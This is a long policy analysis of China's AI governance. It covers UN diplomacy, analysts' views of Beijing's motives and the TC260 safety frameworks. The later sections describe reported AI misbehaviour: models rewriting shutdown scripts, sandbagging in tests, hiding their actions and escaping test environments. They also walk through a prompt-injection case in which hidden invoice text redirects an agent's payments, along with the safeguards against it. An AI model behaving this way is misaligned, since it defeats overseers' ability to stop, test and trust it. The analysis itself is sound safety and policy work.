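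The resolution had more than 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* (2024). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked the United States for its "positive role". In the same remarks he attacked an American proposal to restrict investment in Chinese AI.

The United States could therefore vote for capacity building, or at least let it pass, and still restrict the flow of chips and money to China. Most governments agree that poor countries should get help with AI. The resolution is good evidence of that agreement but offers little evidence on whether they also share China's view of export controls. It also does not oblige anyone to pay for the help, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding.

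China followed it with the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented on 25 September 2024 at a meeting in New York that China hosted with Zambia. Representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations attended, according to Geopolitechs. The plan consists of five "visions", which respond to the Global South's expectations, and ten actions, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Global Times' *China announces AI capacity-building action plan* (2024) reported that Wang told the meeting that countries should not use AI as a tool to maintain hegemony. By hosting the meeting with Zambia and criticising hegemony there, China tied practical help to its political complaint, and Chinese officials have presented the two together ever since.

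The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, from that July's World AI Conference, is the broadest of these texts. It calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity". In economics, a public good is something nobody can be kept from using, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Street lighting is an example. A model that anyone can download comes fairly close, but chips don't, because only one user at a time can have a chip's full power. The phrase is therefore better read as a wish than as a description.

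The plan, published in English by Xinhua as *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has thirteen points. China wants countries to remove technical barriers, build data centres and clean power, and help the Global South develop AI that suits local conditions. It also wants leading AI countries to support developing ones with joint laboratories, training, shared datasets and mutual recognition of safety tests. However, the plan uses the verb "encourage" and places no duty on any country, including China.

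China's plan calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive" technical resources but leaves each government to decide what is sensitive. An American official could therefore cite this wording to defend chip controls.

### Why China wants the UN as the main channel

Sun called the UN "the most universal, representative and authoritative international organization" and said that China has always supported it as the main channel for governing AI. The official reason has some merit, because rules on AI will affect every country and only the UN includes nearly all of them. Wealthy democracies have written many of the existing AI principles in smaller groups that most developing countries do not belong to.

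China also has its own reasons to prefer the UN. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, where developing countries, many of them friendly to China, are the majority. China would be an outsider in a group of rich democracies. Geopolitechs (2025) pointed out that in the two governments' plans of July 2025, the United States emphasised American leadership in setting global standards, while China emphasised the UN.

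Xi wants a "consensus-based" framework "at an early date". These aims conflict, because consensus lets any determined government delay or weaken a text. This partly appeals to China, which can block rules it dislikes. But it also makes the UN unlikely to remove the chip controls, because the United States would refuse to agree.

In the July 2025 plan, China supported the "establishment and operation" of two UN bodies, an international scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both the following month. The panel's experts assess evidence on AI's capabilities and risks, and the Dialogue is a forum for governments and others to discuss policy. In August 2026, Sun praised both as important platforms for building consensus.

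This support is consistent, but it requires little of China because neither body can bind a government or inspect a company. It does carry some risk, since the panel might publish findings that embarrass Chinese developers. The support would mean more if Chinese officials gave the panel unpublished results of safety tests on Chinese models. China has meanwhile founded WAICO outside the UN, which is somewhat inconsistent with treating the UN as the main channel.

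### Does fairness require the most advanced models?

In its official texts, China mostly asks for useful AI. Speaking about access to AI in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang asked countries to make "full use of existing AI achievements" (Geopolitechs' translation). The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) is about using AI in countries' economies and social development. A flood warning system or a tool that helps nurses recognise malaria doesn't need the best model available. If fairness means that people in poor countries should benefit from AI, a good older model, with the electricity and trained staff to run it, helps them more than a licence to buy the newest chips.

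Countries have a few reasons to want more than that. If the most advanced models can break into power grids, countries may need models of similar strength to find and repair their own weak points first. Officials who have never worked with such models will also find it hard to judge the risks or negotiate the rules. And if leading models speed up research, a gap that looks harmless today may widen each year. But a government could meet much of this need without training its own model, which few countries could afford. It could use an advanced model through a supplier it trusts or share one with its neighbours.

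China's own demand for access differs from that of poorer countries. Its companies want the most advanced chips so they can train models that compete with the best American ones. Other countries' poverty doesn't justify that demand, and China already has plenty of useful AI. China would have to appeal to a principle such as equal treatment in trade, under which it may buy what other countries may buy. That principle is respectable, but Washington can answer that China is a military rival. It can't give that answer to a Zambian hospital that wants to use AI, so Chinese officials gain a good deal by presenting the two demands as one.

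China says it wants the most capable AI models to spread widely and to stay under human control. The official texts do not address the fact that wider spread makes these models harder to control.

### Whom does sovereignty protect?

Sun said that AI "should fully respect the sovereignty and cultural diversity of all countries", and the July 2025 plan has similar language. Sovereignty is the right of a state to govern itself without outside interference, so it primarily protects governments.

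Sovereignty can also protect people. A small country that insists on its own privacy law can stop a foreign company from collecting its citizens' medical records. Much of the world remembers what happened to people who had no state of their own to defend them. This helps explain why the word "sovereignty" is so popular in Africa and Asia, and why Western critics are wrong to treat it as a mere excuse for censorship.

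The protection works only as long as the government acts in its people's interest. A government could use the same right to demand that a chatbot never mention a corruption scandal. It could also accept a model that works well in the official language but not at all in a minority language, and still say that AI respects the nation's culture. Sun does not say who decides what a country's culture is, and in practice it will usually be the state. Xi's demand that "humanity's common values" shape AI does not settle what a government may require. In Chinese diplomacy the phrase stands for peace, development, fairness, justice, democracy and freedom, and China holds that each country may pursue these in its own way.

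The texts do mention individuals. China's July 2025 plan repeats the 2023 Initiative's requests on privacy and discrimination and adds protection of the digital rights of women and children. The UN resolution recalls the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which is about what governments owe to people, and JURIST notes the resolution's call for AI that fully respects human rights. China sponsored that wording, so others can fairly hold it to those terms. But like the 2023 Initiative, Xi and Sun offered no way for citizens to challenge their own government's AI, and a General Assembly resolution cannot provide one.

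## How outside analysts read the position

Outside analysts mostly agree on what Chinese officials have said about AI but disagree about why they said it. Some believe China's leaders increasingly fear dangerous AI and might therefore agree to limits on it. Others think the leaders mainly want to protect social stability and the Party's authority, or that talk of safety and fairness helps China compete with the United States. One government can have all of these motives, and several analysts hold more than one view.

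### Fear of dangerous AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be deadly and wants governments to jointly halt its development, makes the most hopeful case. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists, some from well before Xi's keynote. In July 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos that "reckless competition among countries" would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that everyone ignores.

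MIRI chose these statements to show that China is open to a deal, so its memo leaves out awkward ones such as Guo's complaint about fear-mongering. In the July version, MIRI wrote that Xi had warned that AI "could escape human control". In October, it replaced this interpretation with a direct quotation. The change was wise because Xi asked for measures to prevent loss of control without saying how likely he thought it was.

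The evidence about scientists is stronger. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* found that the scientists gave most of their warnings in Chinese, on local platforms and often in speeches to entirely Chinese audiences, so they were probably not trying to impress foreigners. Chinese researchers were also publishing about 60% more papers a month on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to Concordia AI figures in a column in Jewish World Review.

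Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment make a similar point about official guidance in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), arguing that version 2.0 of TC260's safety framework was mainly for readers in China. The CAC released it at a domestic cybersecurity event the week before the UN General Assembly met, and China presented a different AI initiative there. A text that Chinese standards writers will use is better evidence of what experts believe than a speech to diplomats. But Sheehan and Singer caution that control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules, and that China still gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

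In November 2026, *Qiushi* published a warning about AI under the name Qing Yuan. According to an excerpt on the journal's website, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. jacquesthibs also cautions that the article may reflect only the journal's own view and that it does not call for slowing down.

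Qing's advice is much milder than the warning. According to a second excerpt on *Qiushi*'s website, Qing thinks rival blocs cannot soon reach a broad agreement, so countries should start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is a sensible way to build trust, but a slow one if human survival is at stake.

Even analysts who believe China's concern about AI safety is real differ on how much agreement it makes possible. Singer wrote for the Carnegie Endowment in May 2026 that this was "a much better time than 2024" for talks between the US and Chinese governments. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan says that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably not possible now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons and the two exchange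 limited information on threats and testing methods. If Chinese officials said they tested for a danger, the Americans could ask detailed questions and learn from the answers whether anyone had thought seriously about it, without having to trust the claim itself.

### Stability and the Party's authority

Arcesati is more cautious. She told DigiChina that even after Xi mentioned loss of control, it is "not immediately clear" that Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. If the July essay in *Qiushi* represents the Party's view, she says, the Party seems to favour a wider idea of human control that includes keeping human judgement and power. But she says Xi's phrase "inherent risks" could show a growing worry about unpredictable AI.

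Qing's November article partly addresses her doubt, because it discusses AI with unexpected goals, which is what alignment researchers worry about. However, the article is still better evidence about the journal than about Xi.

Other writers go further and treat the Party's power as the central concern. State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an article on AI in September 2026. Sacha Halter (2026), introducing a French translation of it in *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA*, says that the Party worries most about what AI might do to its hold on politics. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, says that in its diplomacy China promotes a global governance framework that prioritizes sovereignty and state control and gives little room to anyone outside government. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute's report on Chinese AI and human rights, *The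 party’s AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), has an introduction titled "From AI safety to political control".

The best argument for this view is that binding rules are a bigger commitment for a government than speeches, and China's binding rules have mostly been about content. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society also heard this view at the World AI Conference in July. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), he writes that people close to the regulators described "safety" in practice as security and control of information. AI companies mostly did not treat loss of control as a priority, though some safety institutes were paying it more attention.

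The threat of job losses from AI gives the Party another reason to worry about stability. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan writes that officials fear unemployment caused by AI and are also "increasingly worried about Chinese people worrying" about it. Because the government's main concern is public order, it has to take that anxiety seriously even if most jobs turn out to be safe.

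Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, attended the same conference and was more impressed. He agrees that *anquan* used to mean mostly public safety and social stability, but he thinks this is beginning to change. He describes a growing network of institutes that study and test advanced models. A leading safety researcher joked to him that Xi's remarks on safety "could have been written by me". Graylin and Triolo may both be right, because institutes can do serious work that companies and regulators have not yet taken up.

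Sheehan and Singer point out that an AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control. Even a leader who cared only about power would therefore have good reason to fear such a system. In other cases, threats to the Party's authority and threats to human control are separate. A chatbot that criticises Xi but does whatever its user asks threatens only the Party's authority. A system that never says anything forbidden but deceives its testers is dangerous to everyone, and a regulator who checks only its political answers would approve it.

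### Competition with the United States

Lu attributes the new emphasis on safety to the progress of Chinese AI. When Chinese models were well behind, she told DigiChina, officials considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate particular uses. Now that the models are close to the best American ones, China wants to lead, and a credible leader has to address the worries that other countries share. Doing so matters most where Chinese and American companies compete for customers.

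Lu doesn't conclude that the concern is false. She leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic", and thinks safety may be one of the few subjects where American and Chinese interests overlap. Her account of the timing is incomplete, since Zhang spoke about the stop button in 2023, when Chinese models were much weaker. But he was addressing foreign diplomats, so he may have had China's reputation in mind even then.

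Schaefer applies a similar argument to openness. She sees the popularity of Chinese open models as a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. This could happen gradually, as a government that builds its services on a free Chinese model trains its programmers to use it and later finds it easiest to buy Chinese cloud services and chips as well. But the supplier can't take back a model the government has already downloaded, so the government would be less dependent than a customer who rents an American model over the internet.

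Schaefer expects stricter rules inside China, which would suggest that the safety talk is not only for foreigners. She also doubts that all of China's plans will succeed, and she will not believe WAICO is gaining real traction until a broader range of countries joins.

Costigan sees the same effort to win friends outside the West, and warns Washington against dismissing it. Most countries have no leading AI company, so China's promise to protect them from exclusion probably appeals to them. She doubts that China would keep its promises of diversity and equality when they conflict with its politics. Taiwan is building a language model on local data, including minority languages, and she can't imagine Beijing supporting it. Taiwan is an unusually hard test, though, because Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. We would learn more from how China reacts when a friendly country in Africa or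 Latin America chooses an American model.

*Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (The Strategist, 2026) gives the harshest reading. It calls China's efforts "largely self-serving" and aimed at catching up and exporting illiberal values. It quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who says China wants access to foreign chips, models and talent because "that is what it needs at this stage". If Gao is right, China's enthusiasm for openness should fade as it needs other countries less.

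Graylin thinks the sceptics are "right about motive but wrong about consequence", because an agreement made out of self-interest can still be worthwhile. He judges an arrangement by whether it improves on the present situation and gives each side something it can check. His example is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to avoid collisions while expecting to remain enemies.

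### Views from China and the Global South

Some Chinese scholars argue for cooperation in much the same terms as MIRI or Carnegie. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that some AI risks are too large for any country to handle alone. One danger is that in a crisis a government may mistake another country's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants China and the U.S. to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" and includes loss of control among the risks they share.

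Others distrust American talk of safety as much as The Strategist distrusts China's, and each side suspects the other of using safety to get ahead. In September, Chinese experts told the Global Times that Americans on both sides of the slowdown debate want to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). According to the column in Jewish World Review, the main difficulty is persuading Chinese officials that "AI safety is not another name for holding China back".

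Gao Wen, who directs a large AI laboratory in Shenzhen and advises the government, is concerned about the risks of advanced AI but opposes limits on its development. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities, and on technical measures to control it, according to the Carnegie Endowment. On 2 December 2026 he told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "because of one concern or another", as Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*. He wanted rules that make AI systems trustworthy instead. His position is consistent, but it would disappoint anyone who expected Chinese scientists to support a halt once they understood the danger.

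Governments in the Global South seem to care less about China's motives. India and many other governments judge AI governance by who can use the most advanced models and on what terms, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The UN received more than 1,500 submissions for its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Graylin reports that most non-government groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized capacity building. Governments that need computing power and trained staff can accept both from China without deciding whether Xi is sincere.

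### Where the predictions conflict

Much of the evidence in this debate fits every view. Chinese leaders have talked more about safety as Chinese models have improved. This could be because stronger models are more dangerous, because they can disturb public order more, or because they give China more reason to appear responsible. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that policy has long swung between control and growth, depending on how leaders see China's technology and economy. Another speech about human control would therefore do little to settle the debate. The table lists evidence that would help settle it.

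| Question | Would suggest fear of dangerous AI | Would suggest concern for stability and the Party | Would suggest competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does "control" mean? | Officials define it to include AI that deceives people or resists shutdown | Officials define it mostly by content and public order | Officials define it mostly as freedom from foreign suppliers |
| Do the rules bind developers? | Companies must prove they can control a model, even if this delays it | New duties mostly concern content and jobs | Strong promises abroad, weak duties at home |
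| What do regulators monitor? | Dangerous abilities and behaviour, including inside companies before release | What models tell the public | Leaks of technology to foreigners |
| Why restrict open models? | To keep dangerous abilities from everyone, Chinese users included | To stop users from removing censorship | To keep the best models from foreign rivals |
| What do developing countries get? | Safety tests and help in using them | Tools for controlling information | Help that works only with Chinese products |
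| What does China want from Washington? | Exchanges on safety with no price attached | Respect for each state's control of its own AI | Looser chip controls in return for safety measures |

Analysts can still misread a single observation. If China barred foreign users from a model that is good at hacking, it might be preventing attacks or saving the model for its own spies. Knowing whether Chinese companies could still use the model would help analysts tell which.

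Bargaining is also hard to interpret. Sheehan thinks the United States should walk away if Chinese officials are interested only in trading safety for chips, since a half-hearted concession won't make AI safe. Graylin found that his Chinese contacts most often asked for companies to be removed from American sanctions and export-control lists, which fits the competitive view. But governments often ask for something in return for steps they would take anyway. A safety measure would be better evidence of real concern if China adopted it without a foreign audience, and if it slowed China's leading companies and did not help the censors.

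## What "control" means in China's three safety frameworks

The most detailed official account of controllable AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has revised every September since 2024. The latest version discusses models that deceive their testers and refuse to shut down, two of alignment researchers' biggest worries. But it also counts forbidden content and a cut in the supply of foreign chips as safety risks, and it uses "loss of control" for several different problems.

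### Who wrote the frameworks

TC260 works on the Framework under the CAC's guidance and releases it during China's yearly cybersecurity week, most recently on 14 September 2026. The national computer emergency response team, which normally deals with hacking and network failures, organised the drafting of version 2.0. Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei listed in its acknowledgements. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own data and technology centre, along with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

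Much of the text treats AI as software with flaws that attackers can exploit, because many of these people work on cybersecurity. The companies probably made the advice more practical, and perhaps milder, since they would have to follow it.

All three versions are guidance. In a state television interview, the law scholar Wen Yuheng compared version 3.0 to a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company (CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). The Framework is therefore better evidence of what experts close to the regulator consider dangerous than of what companies do about it.

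### How loss of control moved up the list

TC260's Framework sorts risks by source. Besides the inherent and secondary risks that Xi mentioned, it covers application risks, which arise when people misuse AI or when AI goes wrong in use.

| Version | Risk classes | Where AI escaping human control appears | Grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2024) | Inherent, application | Last entry under "ethical risks" | The idea of grading AI systems, without a method |
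| 2.0 (2025) | Inherent, application, secondary | A new governance principle, and the top of a list of principles for trustworthy AI | Three factors, five levels |
| 3.0 (2026) | Inherent, application, secondary | Preface, fifth principle, inherent risks and secondary risks | The same three factors |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) has 26 risk entries. The last, after discrimination and changes to the "traditional social order", is AI escaping human control. The framework describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and attempts "to seize control from humans". It doesn't explain why an AI would do any of this. It also didn't need to include self-awareness, because a program can copy itself or take over other computers without being aware of anything.

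The official English version calls this "a risk". Reuters read the Chinese more cautiously, as something that "could not be ruled out", in a report The Straits Times published as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Version 2.0 adds that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it seeks power. This matters because a leap would leave little time to react. Version 2.0 also adds the principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle guards against threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times.

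China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the thinking behind the Framework, from simply preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. That slightly overstates the change, because the Global AI Governance Initiative had already called for human control in 2023, and version 1.0 was supposed to implement the Initiative. The more important change was that version 2.0 proposed ways for people to intervene.

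TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) has five principles. The first is to be tolerant towards innovation, allowing mistakes but keeping a firm minimum standard of safety. The second is that regulators should grade risks and respond quickly, and the third is that they should combine technical measures with clear duties for developers, service providers and users. The fourth is to promote international cooperation, including through WAICO. The fifth is to prevent loss of control, and under it the framework names "loss of control of agent behaviour" (智能体行为失控) as a prominent risk. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as booking travel or changing files, instead of only answering questions.

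The rest of the fifth principle repeats the risk paragraph of Xi's July keynote almost word for word. A Chinese official body would be expected to adopt the leader's language, so the passages that don't come from Xi are better evidence of what TC260's drafters think.

The first principle is one such passage. In version 1.0, it promised timely action on risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. Version 3.0 adds human survival and development to the list. The general aims changed too. Version 1.0 included safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests", while the matching paragraph of version 3.0 drops this aim and promises to study common guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The attention to catastrophe is real, but the omission may not mean much, because national security still appears a few lines later.

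### Models that deceive testers or refuse to stop

Version 3.0 lists behaviour that departs from expectations as an inherent risk. TC260 writes that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around security measures. It may even deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

A box below the entry gives examples from industry reports. Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script. Others detected that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse, or covered up their actions, to get a better assessment. Still others exploited flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, broke out of it and entered real systems outside.

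Alignment researchers study all of these. Deliberate underperformance, which they call "sandbagging", is a serious problem for regulators. If a model can break into a bank's network but hides that ability when a regulator tests for it, the reassuring result makes people less careful with a dangerous system.

TC260 similarly concludes that this behaviour poses new challenges to AI's "operational controllability" (操作可控性), its "interruptibility" (可中断性) and the value of safety tests. This is the clearest evidence in the three versions of what "controllable" means. Here the term includes people's ability to stop a system that acts to keep running. Most foreign readers assume this sense, which has nothing to do with censorship or foreign suppliers.

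The drafters also come close to stating the alignment problem. In the entry on unreliable safety mechanisms, they write that insufficient "safety alignment" (安全对齐) during training leaves a model unable to internalise safety rules. This suggests that more or better training would fix the problem. Many alignment researchers fear that it might not, because a capable model could learn to behave well only when someone is watching. Training would then remove only the bad behaviour developers can see. TC260's own examples of models covering up their actions point to this harder version of the problem, but the drafters don't pursue it.

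The box relies on industry reports and names no company or country, so a Chinese reader might not realize that the problem affects Chinese models as well as American ones. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI agents escaped in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a British government test environment in August.

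In an entry on cyberattacks, TC260 goes further and writes that an agent with a legitimate task may form an intention to attack by itself and carry the attack out, which in serious cases could cause large-scale incidents without warning. The official argument for managing AI risk while development continues depends on signs of trouble appearing early enough for people to act, but the government's own technical advisers describe a case here in which those signs might not appear in time.

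This technical document shows that people who advise the CAC, China's main AI regulator, worry about alignment, and that the CAC was willing to back their warning publicly. It doesn't show what Xi thinks, and it can't settle whether China's leaders worry about alignment, which Arcesati doubted.

### AI that improves itself

The boldest statement in any of the versions is in the preface to version 3.0, where TC260 writes that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It adds that people need to watch whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond human foresight and control.

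Recursive improvement means AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. If each round is faster than the last, developers have less and less time to test a model before the next one arrives. They also come to rely on AI to check the work, because no person can read it all. An error in one model's goals could then pass to its successors without anyone noticing.

According to the Korea Times' summary of Thorbecke's column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the Framework warns that AI "may show a self-accelerating trend". The Chinese text is stronger and says the trend has already appeared. TC260 is more cautious in what it asks people to do about it. The preface calls only for "attention and vigilance" (关注和警惕), which is a small response to the possibility that AI will outrun human control.

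On the next page, the framework calls AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), as version 1.0 did. Over two years, the warnings became much graver, but the order of priorities stayed the same. That order is defensible if safety work keeps pace with the technology, and the framework promises governance that will "run alongside" (随行伴跑) it. This requires the regulator to move as fast as the developers, but TC260 revises its guidance once a year, and self-improving AI could change a great deal between revisions.

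### What Xi's "inherent and secondary risks" shows

Arcesati suggested that Xi's use of "inherent risks" in July might reflect a growing worry about unpredictable AI. This is less likely because version 1.0 of the Framework already had a class of inherent risks (内生安全风险) in 2024, which China Media Project (2024) translated as "endemic". SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that version 2.0 added a class of secondary risks (衍生), which it translates as "derivative". (Geopolitechs says version 1.0 had this class too, but the text of version 1.0 has only two classes.) Both terms were therefore in the Framework ten months before Xi's keynote.

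The connection can be hard to see in English. Even within version 3.0, the official translators call the same Chinese class "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another.

Xi's paragraph also covers application risks, which his phrase leaves out. He asked governments to prevent "abuses and malicious use", which is close to how TC260 describes these risks. The paragraph reads as if a speechwriter had summarized the Framework. If so, Xi's words are little evidence of any new worry about how models work, but they do suggest that technical guidance can reach the top leadership even when it has no legal force.

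The class of inherent risks is also much broader than its name suggests. Its 17 entries in version 3.0 include made-up answers, biased algorithms, poorly labelled training data and faulty chips, as well as deception. A leader who mentions inherent risks could mean any of these.

Guo's reply in September is somewhat better evidence, because he used Xi's phrase and pointed to version 3.0, which lists models that deceive their testers and refuse to stop among inherent risks. However, he may not have read that part of the document.

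### Other problems under the same heading

TC260 lists foreign export restrictions among AI's inherent risks, in the same class as hallucination and deception. In version 1.0, it writes that certain countries may use "technology barriers and export restrictions" to disrupt the AI supply chain. Version 3.0 repeats the complaint and adds technological monopoly. Chinese diplomats make the same argument about American chip controls.

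Losing chip supplies may well create a safety problem, for example if a company can no longer repair the computers that run a hospital's AI, but the risk comes from another government's policy rather than from AI itself. Its inclusion in the list shows that the drafters use "controllable" partly to mean free from foreign pressure, as Arcesati said officials often do.

"Loss of control" also has several meanings. In version 1.0 it can mean an ordinary failure, as when a self-driving car stops responding properly after an attack. Sheehan and Singer report that version 2.0 has a passage on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here the authorities lose control over knowledge they want to keep from spreading. The AI may be doing exactly what its user asked, as when it explains to a terrorist how to make a nerve agent.

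Version 1.0 already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to make or use such weapons, and could help people design cyber weapons. It told developers to keep sensitive material on weapons out of training data and to trace how customers end up using their systems. Version 2.0 kept the advice on training data but also warned that extremists could get weapons knowledge through retrieval, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Cleaning the training data can't prevent that, because the model finds the material after training, so a developer would also have to control what the model can look up and what it explains.

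#### Content and social stability

Political content and public order have a larger place in version 1.0 than AI seizing control. Six of its 26 entries mainly concern what people read and believe, or the social order:

- harmful content in training data;
- output that threatens, among other things, "ideological security";
- AI content that people mistake for the real thing;
- "information cocoons", in which people see only what suits their existing views;
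- "cognitive warfare", including interference in other countries' affairs;
- disruption of traditional views on work, having children and education.

Some of these, such as deepfakes that get past a bank's identity checks, would worry any government. But protecting ideological security means protecting official ideas from competition, which doesn't make AI less likely to cause an accident.

Version 3.0 puts less emphasis on content and more on what AI systems do. In version 1.0, the application risks began with the safety of information and content. They now begin with agents, followed by robots and other embodied AI, and then cyberattacks. Only two of the 17 inherent risks mention illegal output, while the entry on unexpected behaviour has its own box. Wen Yuheng gave CCTV News a plausible reason for the shift, which is that agents' actions now extend from computers into the physical world.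 A robot that misreads its surroundings can injure someone, not just embarrass the authorities as a chatbot does when it says something forbidden.

However, the order of a list doesn't necessarily reflect priorities, and in 2025 Sheehan and Singer expected content control to remain prominent.

The word "alignment" can also have a political meaning. In June 2026, Xinhua's website and a state research institute, among others, published an industry guide to the security of AI assistants. According to Xinhua's website, a good way to achieve "value alignment" (价值观对齐) is to build assistants on Xinhua's news archive, with its "mainstream values". The website has a product to sell, but a Chinese company that reports progress on alignment could still mean this political kind.

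### What TC260 tells developers to do

In version 1.0, TC260 advised developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, remove features that people might abuse, and keep services within a preset scope. This was sensible advice for a chatbot, but an agent is harder to confine because its usefulness depends on choosing steps that nobody listed in advance.

Version 2.0 was more specific about human override. Sheehan and Singer quote its instruction that developers build "a human control system" into critical stages, so that people keep "the final decision-making authority". For extreme situations, the drafters suggested "circuit breakers and one-click control". Presumably a circuit breaker stops a system automatically once it passes some limit, and one-click control lets a person stop it immediately. According to Geopolitechs, developers should also be able to return to an earlier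 version of a model if a new one goes wrong.

The examples in version 3.0 show how such measures can fail. A stop button is useless if the model can rewrite the program behind it, so the button has to be somewhere the model can't reach, such as with a data centre operator who can cut the model's network access. Returning to an earlier version works only if the newer one hasn't already copied itself elsewhere. Good engineering can do a lot about both problems, but the developer has to treat the model as something that might resist, which most software engineers have never had to do.

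TC260 gives each risk class in version 3.0 its own set of countermeasures. These take up about twelve pages of the English text, with roughly three for secondary risks. TC260 classes refusing to shut down as an inherent risk, but AI escaping human control altogether as a secondary one, alongside effects on the environment and culture. An engineer may therefore treat the first as a bug to fix and leave the second to social scientists, although one could lead to the other.

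Appendix 2, a risk management framework for agents, takes up about nine pages of the Chinese text, nearly twice as much as the appendices on grading and trustworthy AI combined. In May 2026, the CAC and other bodies issued separate guidelines that ask developers to be able to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines also state that users should have the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times.

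Developers still lack good ways to check whether these safeguards work. CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said China urgently needs to fill gaps, including in the regular professional testing of safety guardrails.

### An office agent with email and payment access

Suppose a trading company gives its accounts department an AI agent that reads email, matches invoices to orders and pays suppliers. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to pay all future bills into a new account.

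The table matches the relevant entries in version 3.0 with safeguards from version 2.0 and from the June industry guide, which is not part of the Framework.

| Risk in version 3.0 | Class | What could happen in the company | Safeguard | Where the safeguard comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | Inherent | The agent obeys the hidden text | Defend against malicious text in whatever the agent reads | Industry guide |
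| Behaviour that departs from expectations | Inherent | Told to clear every bill by Friday, the agent raises its own payment limit | Circuit breaker and one-click stop | Version 2.0 |
| Misuse of identity and permissions | Application | A thief steals the agent's login and pays himself | Give the agent only the access it needs | Industry guide |
| Errors in reasoning and planning | Application | The agent takes a price quotation for a bill | A person reviews high-risk actions | Industry guide |
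| Compromised tools | Application | A plug-in returns false bank details | Check outside tools for weaknesses before deployment | Version 2.0 |
| Corrupted memory | Application | The agent stores the false account number and uses it again next month | Encrypt the memory and protect it from tampering | Industry guide |

A payment limit belongs in the bank's system, where the agent can't change it. The company should also keep logs, another safeguard in version 2.0, so that it can later identify the email that caused the problem.

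#### Grading the agent

Version 2.0 grades a risk by what the AI is used for, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. According to SESEC, the grades are low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors.

This agent's use raises its risk because it moves money and reads confidential mail. Its intelligence also raises the risk, since it carries out several steps without asking anyone. Its scale is small, as a bad mistake could ruin the company but would probably not spread much further. A risk rating of "considerable" seems about right.

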